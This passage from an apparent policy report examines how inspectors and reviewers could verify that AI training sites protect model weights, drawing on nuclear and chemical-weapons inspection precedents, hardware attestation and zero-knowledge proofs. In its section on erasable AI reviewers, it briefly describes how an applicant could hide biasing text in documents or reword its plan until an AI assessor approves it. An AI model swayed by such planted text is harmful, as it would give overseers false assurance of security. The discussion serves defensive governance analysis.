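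Inspectors learn more at the perimeter and entrances by testing the controls than by looking at them. One inspector can open an alarmed door while another times the guards' response, and a third can present an expired pass. These tests show whether the doors and alarms work and whether the guards on that shift know the rules. Inspectors can have only moderate confidence about other shifts, because guards who know that inspectors are in the building will be unusually careful.

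Tracing cables is probably the most valuable part of the visit. A large training hall has tens of thousands of cables, but the inspectors need to follow only the ones that leave the weight enclave, and a well-designed enclave has few. They follow each one to its other end, including those for cooling, power and fire alarms, and compare what they find with the host's map. Then the applicant repeats the dummy-data test from its security plan. If the gigabyte of dummy data leaves in two minutes instead of two hours, the limit on outgoing data is not working. The inspectors also ask an administrator to try to raise the limit in software. The inspectors can be confident about the exits they can see, but could miss a cable in a shared duct or above a ceiling.

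If the inspectors sealed the racks and unused sockets on an earlier visit, a broken seal means somebody has opened that rack or socket since. An intact seal is weaker evidence that nobody has. In the 1990s, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated dozens of kinds of commercial seal, often within minutes and with simple tools. The inspectors therefore also pick several hours at random and compare the camera footage with the door and repair records. If the footage shows two people at a rack and the records list one, the site's operator has to explain the discrepancy.

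The inspectors next check a sample of hardware against the inventory. Suppose the hall has 4,000 servers and they open 200. If the applicant had secretly moved 400 servers to another site, the inspectors would almost certainly find some missing. If a thief had altered a single server, the inspectors would have only a 5% chance of opening it, and they might not recognise the alteration. Sampling is therefore better at detecting a secret training run, which needs many chips, than weight theft, which may require tampering with only one machine.

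Inspectors can test a two-person rule by having one employee try to copy a dummy file alone. If the software blocks the attempt, it enforces the rule for that way of copying. Watching staff follow the procedure shows little more than that they know how, because they will follow it correctly in front of inspectors. Inspectors can also ask the people who gave approvals last month to explain a few of them. Someone who can't say what a request was for was probably approving requests without reading them.

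Finally, the inspectors interview technicians, guards and researchers separately. They might ask each technician what happens when a partner is off sick and a rack needs urgent repair. If five people describe the same shortcut, it almost certainly exists. Baker and colleagues think that personnel-based methods, such as whistleblower programmes, suit rules that plainly affect most employees' daily work. These methods rely on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, for instance, credits 287 contributors. Interviews are less likely to expose an insider who steals weights, because that person may have no accomplices and will have prepared for the questions.

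### What a visit leaves open

Inspectors can't see whether a chip contains a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory could check by removing the chip's layers one at a time (a modern chip can have up to 100) and scanning each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. They cite a price of $30,000 for an H100, so testing 20 would cost $600,000 before laboratory fees. Testing 20 chips might reveal a flaw that a manufacturer had put into a whole batch, but would probably miss one altered chip among thousands.

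Firmware is also hard to check, because it reports on itself. When a machine starts, its firmware measures both itself and the software it is about to run, so a malicious version could report that nothing is wrong. Inspectors who rely on hardware attestation are therefore trusting the lowest layer of the machine they want to check. A laboratory could directly read the memory that stores the firmware, but again only for a sample.

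Inspectors in the data hall would see nothing unusual if an intruder logged in remotely with an employee's password. They could ask for the login records, but the intruder's session would look like the employee's, and reading those records doesn't require a site visit.

A technician recruited by an adversary can pass every inspection check if they have a genuine badge, a complete vetting file and a work order for each repair. Inspectors can't tell whether the site has such a person, but they can usefully assess how much damage one could do alone.

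Inspectors cannot establish that nobody has already copied the weights. Their findings can also become outdated as soon as they leave. For example, the host could reconnect a maintenance line after the visit, and a finding that the hall had no undeclared exits for data would no longer be true.

### Remedies and what they cost the site

Unannounced visits help catch faults that staff can hide quickly, such as an undeclared cable. They add less for faults that take longer to fix, such as an unshielded wall or 40 unvetted technicians. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, normally requires 24 hours' notice, but as little as two hours for other buildings on a site where inspectors are already working. Unannounced visits would require an AI site to keep escorts on call day and night, and might interrupt sensitive work. The site would also need a way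 to recognise real inspectors, because a spy could pose as one. Guards should hold photographs of everyone on the approved list and confirm each visit with the reviewer.

Resident inspectors would see night shifts, rushed repairs and bad habits that visiting inspectors miss. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant. But a resident inspector would be another person with regular access to the site, possibly a foreign official whose government would like the weights. The site would have to vet and supervise each resident, and the reviewer would have to replace residents before they grew too friendly with the staff.

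Inspectors who stayed at the applicant's gate would have to search people's pockets, because model weights can fit on a storage device small enough to carry in one. Gate inspections worked under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles because missiles are big. Inspectors outside certain factories could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but could not go inside the factories.

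Inspectors can rely on tamper-evident cameras and seals between visits. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. At a training site, the host would have to record and explain every seal it broke for an urgent repair. The applicant would worry about what the cameras filmed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check the cameras on site, so the recordings would not have to leave the building.

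If the inspectors returned every month and opened a fresh random sample of 200 servers, their chance of opening a single altered server would rise from 5% to about 46% over a year. But opening servers during training is expensive because the whole run may have to stop and restart from a checkpoint. The inspectors could reduce the cost by waiting until a breakdown interrupts the run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, so they would rarely have to wait long.

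For the invented applicant, the most worthwhile inspections are probably one visit while the walls are open, a full visit before training, and at least one unannounced visit late in the run, when the checkpoints are most valuable. Seals and cameras could cover the time between visits. Resident inspectors would verify more, but an applicant trying to keep out foreign intelligence services can reasonably object to them.

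### Inspections designed to find hidden computing

Most published proposals for inspecting AI data centres were designed for purposes other than checking the security of model weights. Baker and colleagues, for example, want states to be able to check what models, data and code other states use in large-scale AI work. They say their methods don't necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity. Their 15 "supplementary" methods, which they consider too narrow or too easy to evade for a state to rely on, include cameras, to help show whether anyone has removed or tampered with declared chips, and design checks, to look for rooms that could hold undeclared ones.

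Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. This is partly true of weight security too. An inspector can check that a rack is locked and guarded even when nobody can verify the chip inside it, but locks and guards don't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw over the network.

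The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed. Each state would register its large chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days. Training runs that need approval could not begin until American and Chinese inspectors were at the facility and had agreed in writing. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. Once the treaty's Executive Council called for one, the state would have 24 hours to admit inspectors approved by both it and the accusing state. Officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The delay is less of a problem for finding chips, which are bulky, than for investigating a theft. Someone could send the applicant's weights out over a fast connection well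 within 24 hours and delete the records of the transfer even faster.

The voting rule is a bigger weakness. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to approve each challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues model the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even under that rule, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

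Belfield proposes a more cautious approach, in which inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring features. This caution has historical grounds. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield's narrow inspection would protect a developer's secrets well, but inspectors who looked only at chips would learn nothing about the guards, the technicians or the cables. A security inspection has to examine the site's defences, which makes it harder to limit what inspectors learn.

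The table compares what these methods were meant to find with what they would add to a judgment about theft.

| Method | Original purpose | Use against theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Design check | Find rooms that could hold undeclared chips | Good for finding undeclared doors, ducts and cables |
| Chip count and register | Find chips that have left the site | Very little, since a thief can copy the file and leave the chips |
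| Measuring power use | Find prohibited training | Almost none, since copying a file takes little power |
| Cameras and seals | Detect removal of chips or tampering | Some evidence of who opened a rack |
| Interviews | Expose false declarations | Good for everyday rules, poor for a lone insider |
| Limit on data leaving a group of chips | Stop the chips from joining a larger training run | Good, if the limit is low enough to slow the theft of a compressed file |

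The limit on outgoing data is the most useful overlap. Scher and Thiergart propose it because it hinders training across sites but, like the weight enclave's cap, lets text answers through. Inspectors could test one device for both hindering multi-site training and stopping weight theft, though stopping theft might require a lower limit.

None of these methods alone would show that the weights are safe, and some could make them less safe. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices attached to AI chips could hide espionage functions, and suggest simple, openly published designs that both sides can examine. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of a model during and after training. It would then hold weights from many developers and need at least as much protection as any of those developers.

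Good security may also interfere with verification. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six main ways of checking compliance, and acknowledge that better protection of AI systems could make cyber intelligence harder to gather. A state that relies on spying to catch treaty violations may not want its rival's data centres to reach SL5.

### Why nuclear inspectors do not inspect the guards

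The AI proposals borrow heavily from IAEA safeguards, under which inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA (2025) reports more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, with safeguards in force in 190 states. Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with the material present, so missing plutonium shows up as a discrepancy. Because copying model weights leaves the original in place, an AI inspector could find every file where it was declared to be even after a thief had copied the weights.

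Each state is entirely responsible for protecting nuclear material from theft, according to the IAEA's recommendations (INFCIRC/225), which cover guards, barriers, access and insiders. The recommendations are not binding in themselves, although supply agreements can require states to follow them. An amended convention that took effect in 2016 obliges its members to protect nuclear material, but it did not create a body of inspectors to check that they do.

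The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) sends foreign experts to compare a state's arrangements with international guidance, but only if the state requests it. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, the first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, and teams had reviewed 60 countries by the 100th mission, in Zambia. The IAEA dates that mission to 2023, so the average was fewer than four a year. In 2024 alone, safeguards inspectors made about 30 times as many visits as those 100 missions. By the service's 25th anniversary, the IAEA had counted 96 missions, of which 22 were follow-ups.

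These missions can be thorough. A follow-up in Switzerland lasted 12 days and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, covered computer security as well as facilities and transport. In Romania, a team from eight countries and the IAEA visited a power station and a fuel plant and met the police and the intelligence service. But Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security* lists the country's earlier missions as 1997, 2002 and 2012. The fourth therefore came more than a decade after the third, whereas a frontier model can become outdated in two years.

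An AI body that wanted to inspect security itself would therefore be asking for a right the IAEA has never had. States have reasons to refuse, since a foreign inspector who studies a site's security also learns how to get past it. The closest nuclear precedent is the United States' practice of sending teams to check the protection of nuclear material it has supplied to other countries. GAO reported in 2011 that these teams had made 55 visits since 1994 and had found that sites met the international guidelines only about half the time. The agreements with these countries gave the teams no specific right of access, so they depended on their hosts' cooperation. Chip-exporting countries could write a right of access into their sales contracts.

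The AI body would have more leverage than an IPPAS team because it could refuse permission to train unless the hypothetical applicant and its host agreed to inspections as part of the application. If their government blocked foreign inspectors, a national regulator could do the inspecting and an international team could review the regulator's work, much as Belfield proposes for AI rules in general. The AI body would then need the right to choose the date and, because IPPAS findings are normally confidential, the right to see the results. It would also need far more inspectors than IPPAS has ever used. Visiting ten training sites twice a year would take 20 missions annually, more than five times the IPPAS average.

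## Assessing defences without learning how to defeat them

A reviewer can't tell a strong defence from a weak one without specifics such as alarm layouts, known chip flaws or the red team's account of what nearly worked. Many of these specifics are exploitable detail, meaning information that would reduce the resources an attack needs or make it more likely to succeed. For example, inspectors who traced every cable out of the invented applicant's hall would have a map of its exits that a thief could also use.

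### What a review can give away

Whether a review does more good than harm depends partly on how likely the reviewer's file is to leak. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of stealing the weights if nobody reviews the defences. A thorough review finds flaws, the applicant fixes them, and the chance falls to 10%. But if the state obtained the reviewer's file, the chance would rise to 50%. If the file leaks to the state with probability r, the overall chance of theft is 0.1(1 − r) + 0.5r, or 0.1 + 0.4r, so the review reduces the risk as long as r is below 25%.

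These figures are invented, and a competent reviewer could probably keep one file safe enough. But it would hold a file on every applicant. A state that would otherwise need ten operations against ten developers could get what it wanted from one operation against the reviewer, and might well make that operation one of its few top priorities.

A similar breach happened in January 2024, when intruders entered the online system where CISA kept vulnerability assessments and site security plans for American chemical facilities. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but warned the facilities that the intruders might have had access to the plans. CISA advises the rest of the country on computer security, and a new international body would probably find it hard to be as secure.

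The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in checking AI developers, in which disclosing basic facts, such as a data centre's location, could inadvertently reveal other secrets. The problem is harder in a security review because the reviewer asks for the secrets themselves. Test results avoid part of the problem, since a reviewer can learn that a red team failed without learning what stopped it. But a red team's failure is weak evidence that a state would also fail, so the reviewer will still want to know how the defences work.

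### Kerckhoffs's principle

Some security specialists would reply that a good defence works even if attackers have read about it. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, which the users can change, has to stay secret. By extension, they would argue, a security plan that fails once an enemy reads it was already a bad plan, and hiding it mainly protects the applicant from criticism. Guards, technicians and former employees know much of it anyway.

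The principle holds up very well in cryptography. The US government chose its standard cipher, AES, in an open competition, and anyone can read the design. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion a second would need around 10^19 years to try them all. Knowing the design does not help anyone guess the key, and a user who suspects a leak can replace the key in seconds. Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes, though they may take a long time to find them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography that had been open to study for years.

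A building has no equivalent of a cipher's 10^38 possible keys, so its security depends partly on keeping the details of its defences secret. A burglar who knows when the guards pass a door has a real advantage over one who has to guess. Sensors that cover 95% of a room may be good enough against an intruder who doesn't know about the other 5%. Disclosure is most harmful when it reveals a software flaw that nobody has fixed, because an attacker who knows about the flaw may have little left to do to exploit it.

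It is more useful for the reviewer to ask how quickly the applicant could change whatever leaked. The applicant could change a patrol schedule within a day, or draw a new one at random each night, so the schedule can be treated rather like a cryptographic key. Moving sensors might take weeks, and a flaw in a chip lasts as long as the chip. The applicant should therefore make as many of its secrets as possible easy to replace, and the reviewer should avoid keeping records of the ones that are not. A case for SL4 is weak if it depends entirely on nobody knowing the layout of the hall.

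### How American nuclear regulators restrict such details

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a legal category for this kind of material, called Safeguards Information, which is neither classified nor public. *Protection of Safeguards Information*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists what the category covers, including a plant's overall security plan, alarm layouts, patrol routes, the size and arrival times of response forces, and weaknesses that the operator has not corrected. The regulation requires applicants as well as licensees to protect this information.

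Some of the secrecy ends when the information stops being useful to an attacker. Schedules for shipping nuclear material lose their protected status ten days after the last shipment in a series. The NRC can also disclose a corrected weakness after considering, among other things, whether disclosure would harm other plants with similar systems.

Readers generally need a reason to know the information, an FBI criminal history check and a further check that they are trustworthy. They must lock unattended documents in a container that does not reveal its contents, and they must not use a computer connected to a network that unauthorised people can reach.

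A reviewer of AI training could copy the list of protected subjects almost unchanged, but the handling rules are too weak for evidence about defences against states. For example, they allow people to send Safeguards Information by first-class post in two sealed envelopes, which an intelligence service can open. A file that describes how to defeat an SL4 site needs at least SL4 protection.

The American rules also offer a precedent for showing such material to international officials. A version that the NRC has since replaced gave access to IAEA representatives working under the US safeguards agreement if the NRC had certified them, so the United States controlled which of them could see it.

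### Choosing who reads the plan

The reviewer could avoid building an archive by sending staff to read the plan at the applicant's site. They would work in a supervised room with no copying equipment, and the applicant would check their notes for exploitable detail before they left. Apart from those notes, they would take away only a hash, a short string that software computes from the documents. If the applicant later changed a page, the documents would produce a different hash, but nobody could reconstruct a long plan from the hash itself. The applicant would still have to trust the readers, who could easily remember a detail such as an unguarded stairwell. The hash also wouldn't show whether the plan they read was the one in force at the site, so the reviewer would have to take the applicant's word for that.

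Less would leak if the applicant's own government sent cleared specialists to see everything and told the international reviewer only whether the site met SL4. But the reviewer could not tell whether the specialists had been careful or lenient, so everyone else would have to trust that government, which may want its own company to get the licence.

A treaty between rivals could require approval from assessors on both sides. Adding a second assessor makes an inadequate hall less likely to pass but a good hall more likely to fail. If an American assessor wrongly rejected good halls 5% of the time and a Chinese assessor 30%, and they judged independently, at least one would block a good hall about a third of the time. Joint approval is the most believable of the three verdicts but the worst for secrecy, because an assessor from a rival state would study the defences meant to keep that state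 out.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which relies on American and Chinese inspectors, has several confidentiality clauses. Its technical body would see training code and data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Inspectors sent to a suspected site would report only information relevant to the agreement.

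Another clause undoes much of this by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. The body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Both countries' verification efforts would build on their intelligence agencies, so an applicant that gave the body its security plan would be giving it to the two governments best able to use it. The clause makes sense for catching forbidden training, since neither government would trust a body that could hide evidence of cheating. If negotiators added a security condition to such a treaty, they would have to exempt exploitable details from this requirement.

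### Managed access

Chemical weapons inspectors have detailed rules for entering a site without learning all its secrets. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors carrying out a challenge inspection negotiate with the inspected state over what they may see and do in each place. The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. It can ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to an area.

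In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look in from a doorway. Nationals of the accusing and accused states cannot serve on the inspection team. The convention's annex on confidential information is also legally binding, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

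These rules suit chemical plants because most of a plant's secrets have nothing to do with weapons. The right to hide things covers only information "not related to chemical weapons". In a security review, the inspectors come to judge the sensitive equipment itself, so an applicant that covered its alarm panel would defeat the purpose of the visit. Managed access would still protect the applicant's algorithmic secrets and the host's other customers, since staff could switch off screens and cover other tenants' racks.

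Inspectors can also test some defences without seeing them. They could pick ten of the hall's 60 alarm zones at random, walk through each and note whether the alarm sounds, without learning where the sensors are. If six zones had no working sensor, the inspectors would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one. Knowing which zone is silent could help an intruder, so the applicant should repair it before the inspectors leave.

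States have long feared that inspectors would spy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a report in which the IAEA said there had been no substantiated disclosure of safeguards information since 1970. That is a good record, though spies could have copied files unnoticed. Safeguards files also mostly describe where nuclear material is, which is less useful to a thief than a description of how to get past the guards.

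### Hardware attestation

A chip can report some facts about itself without a human inspector, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. When a protected machine starts, its hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. On Nvidia's system, both the main processor and the AI chips produce these signed fingerprints, and the AI chips release their encryption keys only after the check succeeds.

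The hypothetical applicant could use hardware attestation to show daily that its machines had started the approved enclave software, without revealing the weights or the code. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes extending the technique to defined properties of large AI models. In either case, the reviewer must trust the chip's manufacturer. The fingerprint used in attestation also only identifies the software and doesn't show whether it has flaws.

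Attackers may also be able to forge the reports. In 2025 researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected machines. Both require physical access to the machine, and the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that removing the underlying weakness requires changing the processor's hardware. SC Media reported that TEE.fail can obtain the keys that sign attestation reports, that this could also defeat Nvidia's protections, and that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. With such a key, a dishonest operator could run software outside the protected area while the reports still looked correct.

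In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD's hardware protections that could be exploited without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read supposedly protected memory and forge attestation reports. The hypothetical applicant rents its machines from a host, so its reviewer has to treat that host as a possible attacker.

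*TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres resist the physical attacks better because the attacker has to reach the machine. This is reassuring for an ordinary cloud customer, but it makes the reviewer's argument circular. The reviewer wants evidence about the guards and the host's technicians, but it can rely on the chips' reports only if those people are already reliable. *PAL*M* leaves physical attacks out of scope. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks current chips' confidentiality is unlikely to hold against all state-level capabilities. It also reports that experts disagree widely about verification hardware good enough for rival states. Optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it impossible.

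Hardware attestation is still worth having as an easy daily check. It would catch a careless software change, and it hinders an intruder who has no physical access to the machines.

### Zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof shares nothing beyond the validity of a claim (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, illustrates it with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours a large random number of marbles into each pair, the same number in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket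 of the remaining pair. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob cannot work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, there would have been a one-in-ten chance that Bob left it uncounted.

The three researchers wanted to let inspectors confirm that an object due for dismantling was a real warhead without learning its design. They published a fuller version in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the object onto an array of detectors, which would normally produce a picture of the inside, so the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of a reference warhead's picture. If every detector should end at 5,000 counts, and 3,000 neutrons would reach one of them through the reference warhead, the host loads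 that one with 2,000. A matching warhead then brings every detector to 5,000, with random variation of about 70. The inspector could have predicted this blank picture before the test, so it reveals nothing about the design. If somebody has removed plutonium, a mark appears on the picture. In the 2012 simulations, the method could detect the removal of 800 grams.

A dishonest host might load one array to suit the real warhead and another to suit a fake, so the inspector chooses at random which array goes with which object. The host then has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round and a one-in-32 chance of escaping it in all five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

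*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, identifies some gaps in the scheme. A successful test proves only that the objects match, so if the inspectors have no reference warhead they already trust, every object could be an identical empty container. A failed test can also leak secrets, because a slight misalignment between the object and the detectors leaves visible edges in the picture. If the beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole negative.

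The empty containers illustrate a limit that zero-knowledge methods would also have in a data hall. The applicant could prove an exact statement about its records, such as that each of 5,000 approvals to copy weights carries valid signatures from two different people on the vetted list. It would first give the reviewer fingerprints of the log and the list, and software would then prove the statement without revealing any names. But the proof would still succeed if a thief had copied the weights without logging it. Somebody would have to establish separately that the log was complete, much as somebody has to establish that the reference warhead is real.

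"This site is secure" is an imprecise claim. To prove that the hall would stop an OC4 operation, the applicant would need a list of everything 100 skilled people could try in a year, and nobody has one. Work on proving security properties mathematically is unfinished even for software alone, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it ninth in importance among AI security priorities.

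Marleau and colleagues thought the inspector's late choice was one of the best parts of the warhead scheme, and it would work here without cryptography. A foreign assessor could stay outside the hall and choose, at the last minute, which doors, racks and days of records a national assessor must test. The applicant could not arrange for only the good ones to be tested, and the foreign assessor would learn the results without seeing the layout.

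### AI reviewers that operators erase after use

An AI model could read the whole security plan, question the applicant, answer in an agreed form and then, unlike a human assessor, lose everything it had read. Reading a document does not change a model's weights, so the operators would only have to destroy the working memory and drives, and both sides could watch. Models that can break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network are skilled enough to notice many weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart think that an AI system both sides trust could check complex properties without revealing secrets, though this would depend on the technology developing favourably.

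The model's developer might have trained it to favour one side, or the applicant might hide text in the documents that biases its assessment. An applicant with its own copy of the model could keep rewording its plan until the model passed it, without changing anything in the hall. The reviewer could make this rewording harder by choosing one of several models at the last minute. A separate score for each of RAND's 38 attack vectors would give the reviewer a list of the site's weak points, so the reviewer should get one overall answer and only the applicant should get the details.

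The computer running the model matters as much as the model, because whoever controls that computer could secretly keep the documents. The UN board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. That would be expensive for one review but reasonable if several states shared the cost. The model would still judge only the documents, so somebody would have to check that they describe the data hall accurately.

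### What each method could support

| Method | What the reviewer learns | What can still be hidden | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | The plan, but without copies | Differences between the plan and the site | Usable now |
| National assessor | A verdict | Anything that government prefers to hide | Usable now where the government has specialists |
| Two rival assessors | Two verdicts, while each state learns the details | Weaknesses that both miss, or that one keeps for its own use | Possible now, but politically hard |
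| Managed access | What inspectors can see or test around the covers | Faults in covered or unchosen places | Detailed rules exist, but need adapting |
| Hardware attestation | Which software started on which chips | Physical tampering, flaws in the software and everything outside the machine | On sale, with known attacks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That an exact statement is true | Missing or false records | Usable for some digital records, experimental for warheads |
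| Erased AI reviewer | One agreed answer | Whatever the documents omit or the model misses | Needs research and a trusted machine |

For SL3, a reading room and managed access should be enough, because criminals and insiders are less likely than a state to steal an international body's files. Hardware attestation would add a useful daily check between visits, but not against a technician who can open the machines. A national assessor's verdict would also be enough, though the reviewer has little reason to rely on one when it can read the plan itself. Rival assessors, zero-knowledge proofs and AI reviewers would add little for their cost.

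No single method would support a judgement at SL4. For the invented applicant, a cleared national assessor could see everything, including unfixed flaws, while a foreign assessor chose what to test and received the results. The international reviewer could read the parts of the plan that the applicant can change quickly. Zero-knowledge proofs could cover the approval logs once inspectors had confirmed that the logs were complete. The reviewer should count hardware attestation only for racks whose physical protection had already passed, and use any available AI reviewer for a second opinion. The international reviewer would keep fingerprints of the documents, a list of tests and the two assessors' verdicts. Together, this evidence could justify a finding that the hall probably meets SL4, although a state that distrusted the national assessor could rely only on the tests it had chosen.

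An international reviewer probably cannot verify SL5 security for now. An OC5 operation can last for years, so even details that take a year or two to become useful are dangerous to share, and few governments would let a rival's assessor see them. The reviewer could use managed access to confirm some physical conditions, such as the walls and the absence of outside cables. It would have to rely on the national assessor's findings for the rest, and it should record an SL5 rating as that government's claim. An AI reviewer run in a neutral data centre and erased afterwards could in principle give rival states a judgement they both accepted, but only if they could secure the data centre itself against OC5.

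## Licence conditions and what follows a theft

Suppose both assessors report in early August 2027 that the invented applicant's hall probably meets SL4, apart from two gaps. The host has not finished vetting 12 of its 60 technicians, and it cannot show who installed the firmware on 300 of the hall's 4,000 servers. It expects to replace the firmware within three weeks and to finish the vetting by mid-October. Training is due to start on 1 September. The reviewer can refuse permission, approve the run once the host has closed both gaps, or approve it now and set a deadline for closing them.

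### The licensing decision

Refusal makes sense when an applicant cannot fix a gap or has lied about it. Neither is true here, and a refusal would waste months of work on the building. It might also lead the applicant to train in a country outside the treaty.

If the run has to wait for both repairs, it starts about six weeks late. The hall has 32,000 chips, eight in each server. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, they cost about $1.5 million a day, so the delay would cost roughly $65 million.

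A mid-October deadline for fixing both gaps would avoid that cost but leave the checkpoints exposed in the meantime. In six weeks of a four-month run, the applicant would complete about 35% of the planned computation, or 4.2 × 10^25 operations, twice as many as were used to train GPT-4. The deadline would also be hard to enforce, because the host could guess that the reviewer would rather grant more time than stop 32,000 running chips.

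The reviewer can treat the two gaps differently. If the vetting runs late, the applicant can cancel the 12 technicians' passes, leave the work to the other 48, and continue training. Doubtful firmware has no similar stopgap, because it runs beneath the software that is supposed to detect tampering and could expose the weights from the first day. The host should therefore replace it before 1 September or remove the 300 servers. Removing them would lengthen the run by about ten days.

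So the best decision is to approve the run, but require the firmware before it starts and set a later deadline for the vetting. This leaves 48 people doing the work of 60, and a tired technician with an urgent repair might hold the door for a colleague, so the applicant should check the door records every day until the vetting is complete.

### Conditions the licence would carry

The licence must also cover changes to the hall after the inspectors leave. American nuclear operators may change their security plans without asking first if the change does not make the plan less effective, but they must report it within two months. Two months is half of this training run, so the licence could instead require the applicant to get approval before changing the limit on outgoing data, the exits from the weight enclave or the company that guards the hall, and to give a week's notice of other changes.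 Urgent software fixes should go ahead at once, with a report the next day.

The applicant would repeat its red-team exercises after any major change. It would also repeat the AI-run attacks within two weeks of the release of a model that is clearly better at hacking.

Permission to start training could lapse after six months, and the finding that the hall meets SL4 could lapse after a year. The duty to protect the weights has to last longer than either, because the model will still exist after the training licence expires. The duty could end when the applicant has destroyed every copy, or when the reviewer agrees that anyone can already download an equally capable model.

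When a test fails, the applicant would have a few days to submit a corrective plan. Like the original security plan, the corrective plan would include an owner, a date and a fallback. It would also state what happens if the applicant misses the date, so that nobody has to negotiate this during a crisis.

The reviewer would need the power to intervene faster than that. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for tested shutdown procedures and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are proposals, and they concern dangerous models more than theft. A milder order would often be enough for a theft in progress. The invented applicant trains in a single hall, so it could cut every outside line without interrupting the run. The reviewer could therefore order this on quite weak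 evidence.

### What the applicant would have to report

A duty to report "theft" would leave too much room for argument about when a theft has happened. The licence could define four events, with deadlines that run from the moment staff have reason to believe one has occurred:

| Event | Example | First report within |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed copying | Investigators find part of the weights on a machine outside the enclave | 24 hours |
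| Suspected copying | Outgoing traffic stays near its limit for two nights and nobody can explain it | 24 hours |
| Access without copying | A stranger uses the model through a contractor's account | 72 hours |
| Loss of secrets | A departing researcher uploads the training recipe to a private account | 72 hours |

The deadline for suspected copying needs to be as short as the one for confirmed copying, because acting on a suspicion may be the last chance to stop the thief. If copying out the invented applicant's compressed weights takes 46 days, the thief has less than 7% of the file on the third day, and that portion is almost certainly useless. By the time an investigation confirms the theft, the thief may have the whole file.

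The duty could easily produce many false alarms. To limit them, staff could have the 24 hours to look for an innocent explanation and report only if they find none.

The company should make its first report to the reviewer and to the national agency that deals with foreign intelligence, by telephone or in person, because an intruder may be reading its email. This report only needs to cover which of the four events has occurred, whether it is still going on and which suppliers' products may be involved. The host should have the same duty to report, and each company should tell the other immediately.

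### The reporting rules that exist

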